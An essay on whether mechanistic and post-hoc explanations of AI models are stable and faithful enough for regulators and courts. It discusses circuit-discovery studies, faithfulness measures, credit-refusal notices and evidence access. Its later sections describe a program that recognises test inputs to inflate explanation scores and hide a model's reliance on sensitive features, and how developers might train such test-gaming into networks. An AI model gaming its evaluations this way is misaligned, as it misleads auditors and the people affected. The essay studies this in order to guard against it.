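Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often two analysts would file different statements about the same model if they used the same software with different reasonable settings. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was the one described earlier, in which it completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment and took every setting from a published implementation. The settings covered seven choices:

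- the quantity the software uses to score each connection (seven options);
- what replaces the output of a component that the analyst switches off, such as zero or an average (seven);
- which altered sentences supply the replacement, where the method needs them (four);
- how to measure the circuit's performance (four);
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size (three);
- the wording of the prompts (two);
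- the random sample of prompts (five).

These make 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring options crashed every time because of a fault in the software, which left 15,840.

Each successful analysis produces a circuit, which is a list of connections chosen from the model's 32,491. No authority would want to read such a list, so Mahale wrote a program that turns each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file under Annex IV of the AI Act. The main version has nine possible statements, which combine where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) with how many components it touches (sparse, moderate or distributed).

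The flip rate $F$ is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of analyses that produced a statement, and $n_c$ is the number that produced statement $c$. Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and five report "early layers", three "late layers" and two "middle layers". Of the 45 pairs of analysts, 14 agree and 31 disagree, so $F$ is 69%.

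Mahale's filing rule depends on $\pi^*$, the share of analyses that gave the commonest statement. A provider may file the statement only if

$$\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of disagreement that the authority will tolerate. If it tolerates 20%, at least eight of the ten analysts have to give the same statement, and in the example only five do. No authority has adopted this rule, and the AI Act doesn't ask anyone to file a circuit.

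Of the 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2% (the maximum with nine statements is 88.9%). The most common statement, which placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, had a share of 41.1%, about half of what even a 20% tolerance requires. The next most common, which placed it mainly in the late layers, had a share of 28.5%. The circuits also differed greatly. Two circuits shared a median of 4% of the connections that appeared in either one.

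Mahale then checked whether stricter rules for analysts would help.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
| Circuits of the same size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Fixing any one of the other six choices lowered the flip rate by at most about three percentage points. A standards body therefore couldn't solve the problem by prescribing a single setting. Even the lowest rate in the table is above 20%, the threshold Mahale had set in advance for calling a claim unstable.

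### How far to trust the 73%

The study is a single-author preprint covering one small model from 2019 and one task. The program that writes the statements describes a circuit by where its parts are, which is a debatable choice because another analyst might describe it by what the parts do. Mahale tried nine other ways of dividing circuits by size and got flip rates between 70% and 77%. Another version of the statement, meant for the affected person, focuses on which part of the input mattered. Its simplest form has only two possible answers, and these still differed for 39.5% of pairs.

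More than half of the analyses (52.3%) gave no statement because no circuit met the threshold. Almost every analysis gave a statement under one of the four performance measures, but 78% gave none under another, so about half of the statements came from the first measure alone.

The sizes of the surviving circuits are a bigger problem. About a third of them have just ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A competent analyst would probably not submit such a circuit as an explanation. Small circuits also contribute to the conflict between early and late layers. The most common statement describes distributed circuits, and two-thirds of the analyses behind it gave circuits of 10,000 connections, while the statement about late layers describes sparse circuits.

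An authority could exclude the worst circuits by requiring a minimum accuracy. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and all those with 10,000 connections led to the same statement. But 10,000 connections are nearly a third of the network, and a supervisor would learn little from "many components, mostly in the early layers". At sizes in between, 51% of pairs of circuits with 1,000 connections led to different statements, as did 57% of pairs with 2,000. So the headline figure probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree about this model, but they would still disagree often.

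The circuits do contain some information. Mahale found that statements about them differed for 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections of the same size.

### Why one network can have many explanations

Better software might reduce these disagreements. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated that one network can contain many explanations that all pass the usual tests perfectly, and better software wouldn't change that.

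Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Because the network was so small, the researchers could try every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced its answers without error, and they could interpret each one, on average, as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, and found perfect matches for both.

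In further experiments with other logic functions, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the layers from two units to five. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer interpretations. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may not have this problem, but they think anyone who believes that should explain why the problem would disappear.

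Two analysts who agree on a circuit can still disagree about how good it is. The Mary and John circuit originally kept 87% of the gap between the two names. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) rescored it with small changes in method, varying whether they replaced whole components or single connections, what they replaced them with, and whether they treated each word's position separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit rated the wrong name as more likely.

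Even the order of the arithmetic can change the score. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Adding the gaps first gives 5 out of 5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. An expert who tells a court that her circuit "recovers 100% of the behaviour" should have to state which calculation she used and how widely the scores vary between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual examples.

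They don't think one method is always right, because the method partly defines the question. If an analyst replaces the other components' outputs with averages over similar sentences, she preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the name. If she replaces them with zeros, the circuit also has to work out that a name is needed. In a lawsuit over a loan, the experts would have to agree whether they were explaining why the network refused this applicant instead of accepting her, which is all she needs, or how it processes an application at all.

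Some disagreements disappear once analysts agree on which kind of replacement to use. Miller and colleagues also examined miniature networks that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so there was a right circuit to compare against. Three discovery methods seemed to miss parts of it, but all three found it exactly when the researchers defined the right circuit using the same kind of replacement as the search.

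The choice of examples is harder to settle by agreement. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. They repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets and varied the prompts and settings, using GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Nearly every source of variation produced unstable circuits. In GPT-2 small, a connection's effect on the output varied greatly between sentences even when they calculated it exactly, so approximation errors can't fully explain the instability. They recommend that researchers routinely report how stable a circuit is.

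In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) offer a partial remedy, a new way to score connections. When they drew new samples from the same source, the circuits found with this method overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the leading method, and often more. But wording still affected the circuits. When they tested how GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common.

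Two applicants with the same finances might word their letters differently, and a language model reading the letters might process them through different circuits. The model's provider couldn't then file one circuit as its account of how the model assesses income. An expert in a lawsuit about one applicant has an easier job, because she can study the model on that applicant's letter and close variants of it.

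### Whether the accounts could all be correct

Scientists sometimes accept several descriptions of the same thing. Physicists can write classical mechanics in two mathematical forms that seem to involve different entities but predict identical results. Méloux and colleagues, who give this example, acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. A provider could likewise argue that two different circuits are both correct.

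*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. The researchers studied five open language models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Given a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, the model should answer D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits with the same algorithm.

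In the largest model, two circuits extracted from different samples of equally common words shared only about 39% of their connections, yet a circuit from one sample worked almost exactly as well on another. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one band of word frequency, but they also helped on the other bands. Adding them to the connections shared by every band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band, so they are weak evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for rare words.

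The researchers also copied the full model's internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the copied state's answer at least 94% of the time. These models therefore seem to handle rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits look different.

Tests like these might be unable to detect a real difference, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks that did use two mechanisms. Depending on the first word, a network had to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. This time, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

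Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study weren't interchangeable in this way. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of sentences, hardly more often than if their mistakes were unrelated. Their agreement scored 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, and the score was below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This is weaker evidence against the reply than it looks. We shouldn't expect circuits that barely perform the task to agree, and even good circuits may make different mistakes. In all but the smallest model, Makou's circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, and pairs of them agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. If their errors were unrelated, they would still agree on roughly 79% to 92%. Two circuits could share the main steps but fail on different sentences because they lack different minor connections. Kappa can't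 distinguish that from two unrelated mechanisms. Copying internal states between runs might distinguish them, but Mahale reports no such test.

The statements about early and late layers could also both be partly right. In the published circuit for this task, earlier heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name. An analyst would report early or late layers depending on which of these steps their settings preserved more of. Mahale is right that the statements as filed contradict each other, because the circuit can't lie mostly in both places, but a supervisor who received both might learn more than from either alone.

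In a lawsuit, the two accounts need to agree only on the disputed question. Suppose one expert describes a unit in the both-flags lender's network that is active only when both flags are present, and another describes two connections that have an effect only together. Both imply that the lender would have accepted the applicant if she hadn't moved, so the judge needn't choose between them. If one implied acceptance and the other refusal, rerunning the application without the move would show which was wrong.

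Some disputes, such as whether a network infers ethnicity from postcodes, are harder because there is nothing to rerun. Each expert could predict in writing the effect of a particular change inside the network that neither has tried, and a neutral expert could then make the change. An expert who had merely found one of many circuits that fit the existing data would have no particular advantage in predicting the result.

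### Standards, benchmarks and proofs

Peer review alone doesn't resolve conflicts between analysts' findings. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that each was partly correct, but that their different methods made the results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two studies would have had no warning that another contradicted it.

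Lan and colleagues want researchers to collect replications, failed attempts and criticism on a shared public platform, and to turn the practices that survive this scrutiny into guidelines for auditors. Their early examples include running a method on a random network, trying several kinds of altered prompt, and reporting cases where the explanation fails. They don't want anyone to treat the guidelines as proof that a study is correct, or to rely on them before researchers have tried them. Biologists and doctors already have comparable standards for reporting gene experiments and grading clinical evidence.

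Mahale's filing rule could become one of these guidelines, but it rewards vague statements. Every analyst in the GPT-2 study could have agreed that "the model uses some of its components", and that statement would have passed with a flip rate of zero. The provider also declares which settings are defensible, so it could leave out the ones that give awkward results. An authority using the rule would have to decide for itself how detailed the statement must be and which settings to include.

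It would also need a test of quality. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable. It suggests that statisticians could devise a measure like $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression explains, and could correct for the number of neurons an analyst has screened. Without that correction, an analyst who tests 10,000 irrelevant neurons at the usual 5% level will find about 500 that seem important by chance.

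Shared benchmarks give every method the same models, tasks and scoring, which leaves analysts fewer choices. But the method that scores best on a benchmark may not do well on other tasks. Makou and colleagues report that a version of the EAP-IG method has the best average score on one such benchmark. On their copying task, however, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy in the four larger models, while circuits of the same size from an older algorithm recovered 79% to 99%.

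Causal abstraction is a stricter test of the explanation itself. The analyst first writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate steps. For the both-flags lender, one step might be "count the flags". She then finds where the network stores the count and copies that part of its internal state from the run for a two-flag applicant into the run for a one-flag applicant. If the explanation is right, the network should now refuse the one-flag applicant.

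Méloux and colleagues found many competing explanations that passed this kind of test perfectly, and Lan and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that causal abstraction can become too permissive to be informative. Méloux and colleagues still think causal abstraction could help if analysts applied it in full, which would require them to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

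An analyst can also use a mechanism to prove a limit on what the network will do. For graded flags $A$ and $B$, the unit described earlier for the both-flags lender gives

$$\text{risk} = \max(0,\ A + B - 1)$$

With its cut-off of 0.5, the lender can refuse only people whose flags total at least 1.5. That holds for every possible applicant, tested or not. Another analyst might describe the network differently but could still check the proof, so this approach doesn't require a unique explanation.

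Jason Gross and colleagues used mechanistic explanations to write proofs about the performance of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers (*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Nobody can yet produce a useful proof of this kind for a large language model.

### What a larger replication would settle

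Mahale has registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160m, but hadn't run it when the August 2026 version of the study appeared. It would show whether the result is peculiar to GPT-2 small. It would provide little evidence about the models that banks and hospitals use, and existing results on scale are mixed. In Makou's study, the overlap between repeated extractions fell from about 80% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, and the larger toy networks had more explanations. But toy networks trained on more functions had fewer explanations, and a large language model performs many tasks.

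A replication useful to courts would give several independent teams the same deployed model and a question that a judge might ask, such as whether a credit model relies on ethnicity. A circuit would count only if it reached a minimum accuracy. The organisers would compare the teams' circuits, their answers, and their predictions about untried changes to the network.

If the answers matched but the circuits differed, a court could rely on the answers without deciding which circuit was right. If the answers also differed, one expert's circuit would deserve little weight, however well it scored. Matching answers could still be wrong if every team used the same faulty tool, so the organisers would also need some models in which they had planted the dependence themselves.

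## How the faithfulness of an explanation could be tested for legal purposes

All sides of this debate agree that an explanation offered as the reason for a decision should be faithful to the model. That agreement is of little use to a judge, because researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and two measures can give opposite results for the same explanation.

Explanations are often too vague to be true or false. Suppose a lender's letter gives "recent move" as the reason for refusing a loan. It could mean that the applicant would have got the loan if she hadn't moved, that the lender refuses everyone who has moved recently, or that the move counted for more than anything else in her file. Any of these could be true while the others are false. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so nobody can assess it until someone has said what the explanation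 claims.

### Three measures that disagree

Shanklin and colleagues compare three existing measures. Two of them, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, apply to explanations that name some of the inputs. If $s(x)$ is the model's score in favour of the decision (here, the applicant's risk) and $R$ is the set of named inputs, then

$$\mathrm{COMP}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

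Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester removes the named inputs, leaving $x^{\setminus R}$. A large fall is good because it means the decision depended on those inputs. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps only the named inputs, $x^{R}$. A small fall is good because it means those inputs were enough on their own.

In this example, the applicant has both flags and the explanation names only flag A. The table adds a third lender, the either-flag lender, whose model gives a risk of 1 to anyone with at least one flag.

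| Lender | Risk without flag A | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only flag A | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both-flags | 0 | 1 (best) | 0 | 1 (worst) |
| Either-flag | 1 | 0 (worst) | 1 | 0 (best) |
| Points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two findings about flag A are reversed between the first two lenders, and all four findings are correct. At the lender that refuses only applicants with both flags, clearing flag A would have got her a loan, although flag A alone wouldn't have led to a refusal. At the lender that refuses applicants with either flag, flag A alone was enough for a refusal, but clearing it wouldn't have helped because she would still have had the other flag.

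An explanation that names both flags gets perfect scores on both measures at all three lenders, since removing both flags lowers the risk from 1 to 0 and keeping both leaves it at 1. A lender could truthfully report those scores, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether she needed to clear one flag or both.

The third measure, infidelity, applies to attributions. It compares the change in score that the attribution $\phi$ predicts with the change that actually happens, averaged over a range of alterations $I$ to the input:

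$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

Zero is a perfect score, but the result depends on which alterations the tester chooses. For the both-flags lender, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, and the narrow surrogate's weights are 1 and 1. If the tester clears one flag at a time, the risk always falls by 1. The surrogate's weights predict that fall and score 0, while the Shapley values predict a fall of 0.5 and score 0.25. If the tester also clears both flags together and gives all three alterations equal weight, the Shapley values score better, at 0.17 against 0.33, because they correctly predict a total fall of 1 while the surrogate's weights predict an impossible fall of 2.

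Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their four-input example, a different explanation ranks first under each measure, even though adding an input never lowers the model's score. A lender therefore can't avoid the conflict just by training its model so that each factor moves the score in only one direction, as the Wells Fargo researchers did with late payments.

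### Choosing a test for a credit notice

Shanklin and colleagues' framework defines a test of faithfulness by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the real one, what change in the score counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison and counts a fall in the score as support. A related measure called AOPC removes the top-ranked feature, then the top two, and so on, and averages the falls in the score. The framework covers eight existing measures.

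An average score can hide a failure that matters a great deal to one applicant. Suppose an examiner tries ten altered versions of her application and the lender's claim holds for nine. If the tenth contains the only change she could actually make, the lender's letter has misled her.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that no single measure is right for every purpose. Whoever picks one has to justify it from the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They try this on the Wells Fargo method for choosing the reasons in an adverse action notice. They show that the bank's ranking amounts to a test in which a computer replaces groups of the applicant's factors, $D$, with those of the approved reference. A notice $N$ that names $k$ factors does well if the risk falls further when the group contains more of them:

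$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left( s(x) - s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k} \right)$$

For the reasons given earlier, the legal setting justifies one part of this test, which is comparing applicants with a reference close to the standard for approval. An examiner could use those reasons to criticise a lender that compares applicants with a nearly perfect borrower, although the commentary on Regulation B also accepts the average of all applicants as a reference.

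Shanklin and colleagues don't settle how often to replace each group of factors. To reproduce the bank's ranking, all groups of $t$ factors out of $m$ must together have a weight proportional to $1/(t(m-t))$. With the five factors in the bank's illustration, 60% of the weight goes to comparisons that replace one or four factors, and 40% to those that replace two or three. Regulation B doesn't require those proportions. They keep the bank from counting a joint effect twice, but they can also produce a notice like the one described earlier, which left out the factors most worth correcting. Shanklin and colleagues also leave for later work whether a fall in risk is the right response to look for and whether correlation is the right way to combine the results.

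Congress wanted the notices to educate applicants and to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who must give their reasons are less likely to discriminate. That theory fails if a lender can state a harmless reason in place of the real one, so it supports requiring faithfulness. But neither purpose determines how to divide a joint effect between two legitimate factors.

### Inputs that no applicant would submit

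A tester can clear the "recently moved" flag and still have a realistic application, because many applicants haven't moved recently. But deleting words from a letter usually produces text nobody would write. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how a developer could exploit the difference between original and altered text.

In one experiment, a small program sat in front of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The program had learned to recognise three kinds of text: an ordinary review, the highlighted words on their own, and the review with those words missing. It passed ordinary reviews to the model. It reported complete confidence in the original answer when it received only the highlighted words, and none when it received only the remaining words.

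For heatmaps made from attention weights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. The model's accuracy on ordinary reviews didn't change, and neither did the explanations. Words highlighted at random scored 0.65 with the program, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it. Hsia and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar trick hid a model's reliance on a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP.

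Researchers have tried two fixes. One is to delete the highlighted words from the training data and retrain the model, so that texts with gaps resemble what it was trained on. But the tester is then examining a different model from the one that made the decision. The other is to include randomly masked texts in the original training, which helps only if the company did so before anyone asked for an explanation. Hsia and colleagues say that nobody has yet given a positive argument that the resulting scores are useful.

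A tester can usually avoid the problem with an application form by replacing values with those of real applicants and checking that the altered form could describe a real person. Radiologists could similarly replace part of a scan with an image of healthy tissue, though someone would have to check that the edge of the replaced area didn't affect the score.

### What an expert might have to show

No court or regulator has adopted a full standard for faithfulness, but researchers have proposed or tried most of its parts. The first part is a clear statement of what the explanation claims. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a set of numbers isn't an explanation unless someone defines what the numbers mean. They want developers to find out what users need to know and turn that into a formal problem before designing a method.

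The regional allowance mentioned earlier shows why the wording matters. Suppose two applicants have the same basic pay of £30,000, but one also gets a £5,000 allowance, so her form shows an income of £35,000. The model subtracts the allowance and treats them alike. If a tester deletes the allowance from her form, the model calculates her basic pay as £35,000 and her score changes. It is therefore true that the model uses the allowance, but false that it treats people with allowances differently. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about protected characteristics. A hiring model may give weight to sex because it favours one sex, or because it removes a difference between the sexes that has nothing to do with the job. They note that a readable model can have the same ambiguity, since its printed weights don't show which it is doing.

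An explanation can also be true but give very little information. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the models a lender might be using. They call an explanation informative if the models that fit both the decision and the explanation form a simpler set than those that fit the decision alone. By this definition, counterfactuals are uninformative about a network that could represent any smooth function, and SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

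That seems too harsh on counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan on £45,000 has learned something true that bears on her application next year, if she makes one. But she can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough. Günther and colleagues propose that the developer also disclose either that the model is simple in some stated way or that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. If the lender also promises that more income never raises the predicted risk, she knows that any income above £45,000 would get her the loan, provided nothing else changes.

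This is also a reason to be cautious about *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), which scores explanation methods against the AI Act. It suggests using SHAP or a related method, RuleSHAP, as the main evidence for risk management, and trees or rules to summarise the results for Annex IV documentation. A method's good general score doesn't show that its output is right about a particular lender's model, and the summary simplifies that output further, so somebody would have to check the summary too.

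Fixing the method in advance is standard practice in clinical trials, and some researchers who study AI explanations now do it too. In the GPT-2 study, Mahale set the rules for excluding analyses before seeing any circuits, and drafted two abstracts so that neither result could look like a surprise. An expert witness could file her settings with the court before analyzing the disputed case.

Haufe and colleagues also propose testing explanation methods on data with known answers, such as brain scans with artificial lesions added. They say such tests can only partly validate a method, because no benchmark covers every real situation, but a failure can rule a method out. For legal purposes, testers must know what the model uses as well as what the data contain, because a network may ignore a lesion that is in the scan.

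Controls are also useful when testing faithfulness. When El Kacemi and colleagues trained their legal classifier to reduce stereotyping, SHAP's sufficiency scores worsened. They repeated the training with shuffled word pairs that had no connection to stereotypes, and the scores worsened in the same way. Without that control, an expert could have told a court that removing stereotypes had damaged the explanations. For circuits, Lan and colleagues suggest removing each part in turn to check that every part is necessary.

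*Daubert* makes the error rate relevant, and *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes reporting a cautious upper limit along with the measured rate. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L \le \hat{L}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here $\hat{L}_n$ is the error rate in a random sample of $n$ cases and $L$ is the true rate. The paper applies this limit to a model's predictions, but it works equally well for explanations. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of a lender's letters and finds three that misdescribe the model. With 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than about 15%. If she checks 1,000 and finds 30, the limit falls to about 7%. The limit holds only for letters like those in the sample, and it doesn't show whether a particular applicant's letter is wrong.

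Stability means that reasonable changes in method shouldn't change the answer. Mahale's filing rule and Günther and colleagues' region around the case are both versions of this. But if the model is retrained, a faithful explanation may have to change too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that could account for the Mary and John task in OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in five similar models that other researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. In each of the five, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads met the study's threshold. In OpenAI's model no pair came close, and the smallest set had three heads. An expert who studied last year's version of a lender's network may therefore be wrong about this year's. The result is also mildly encouraging, because a precise question about a circuit had a single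 answer in five of the six models.

None of this helps an opponent who can't check it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, explain that a claimant may need evidence to justify a request for access when only access would provide that evidence. Courts have disagreed about whether to grant access even to the same software. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, the DNA program in *Pickett*, because published descriptions and validation studies seemed sufficient. Cen and colleagues found 24 cases in which parties disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

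*Pickett* reached the opposite result partly because experts had found that the code of New York City's DNA program left out some of the less informative parts of a sample. This omission could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and the documentation didn't reveal it. Access also depends on records surviving. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a Canadian refusal, but officials had already deleted the spreadsheets from the software used in her case, as they did every day.

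The elements would apply differently to each kind of explanation:

| Element | Heatmap | Surrogate | Counterfactual | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim | replacing this region with healthy tissue lowers the score by at least 0.2 | these weights predict the score to within 0.05 for applicants this similar | she would have got the loan on £45,000 | switching off this unit reverses the refusal |
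| Method fixed in advance | network layer, colour scale, replacement for the region | neighbourhood and number of variants | facts the search may change, and how it measures the smallest change | how to switch parts off, and when to leave a part out |
| Known answers | networks with planted shortcuts, including diffuse ones such as darkness | models with planted combinations of factors | models small enough to confirm that the search finds the smallest change | small networks built from known programs |
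| Error rate | share of maps whose claim fails when the tester alters the region | share of applicants whose score the surrogate misses | share of letters that fail a rerun | share of predictions about new interventions that fail |
| Stability | same region after a trivial change to the scan | same main factors with a fresh set of variants | nearby values also succeed | same answer with other reasonable settings |
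| Expert access | run the model on altered scans | run the model and see the surrogate's settings | run the model | the network's weights and internal states |

A counterfactual explanation is the easiest to test because one run of the model is enough. A circuit explanation requires the most access to the model, and there is the least agreement on how to test it.

### Cost, trade secrets and tuning to the test

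Testing all this would be expensive, and Cen and colleagues point out that AI companies hold most of the expertise and computing power. A supervisor could pay for known-answer tests once for each method and type of model, leaving the parties to test only the disputed claim. Courts can also order a small test first. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the judge had a sample of old backup tapes searched to see whether the rest were worth restoring, and later made the employee pay part of the cost. Someone refused a loan may be unable to afford even part of the cost, so the cheapest adequate test is often the only one available to them.

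Companies also object that access would expose trade secrets. Cen and colleagues propose a three-step answer. The judge first considers whether the claimant could prove her case with what she already has, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. If she could already prove it, or couldn't even with full access, the request fails. Otherwise the judge compares the request with the minimum access she would need to reproduce the basis of her claim:

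$$\frac{\text{benefit of requested access}}{\text{risk of requested access}} \ge \frac{\text{benefit of minimum access}}{\text{risk of minimum access}}$$

The company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing, if the substitute serves the claimant equally well and doesn't worsen that ratio. It could also withhold the evidence and let the court assume that the evidence would have hurt its case. In the EU, the company must either way show disputed information to the authority or court under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

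Suppose a borrower thinks a lender's model marks down her ethnic group. The minimum access would probably be to run the model on a sample of applications. If that access is worth $50,000 to her and exposes the lender to an expected loss of $5,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 10. If access to the network's weights is worth $80,000 to her but exposes the lender to an expected loss of $40,000, the ratio is only 2 and the request fails. A judge would struggle to find such figures, and the lender would supply the estimate of its own risk. The test also favours explanations that an expert can check without seeing inside the model. That is reasonable when the borrower is looking for evidence, but if the lender relies on a circuit in the network to explain its decision, she can't test that explanation without the weights. The court should then either order the lender to disclose the weights under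 protection or exclude the circuit from evidence.

Substitutes can also shift work onto the claimant. In *New York Times v. Microsoft*, OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines, and the *Times* said it had spent over 150 hours on the search. The newspapers' programs and results on one of the machines were later deleted, and each side blamed the other.

The last objection is that companies will tune their systems to whatever test the law adopts. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) warns that a valid score can stop being valid once developers build systems to raise it. Haufe and colleagues add that developers can pick the measure that makes their own method look best, which is easy when the measures disagree as much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do.

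Examiners could make tuning harder by using realistic applications and by choosing the comparisons themselves after the company has fixed its model. Hsia and colleagues' program worked because it distinguished test inputs from real ones. If a test application looks exactly like a real one, a model that treats it specially will treat some real applicants the same way. An expert with access to the whole deployed system could also find a separate program like theirs, while an expert who could only submit applications might miss it. The behaviour would be much harder to find if the company had trained it into the network.
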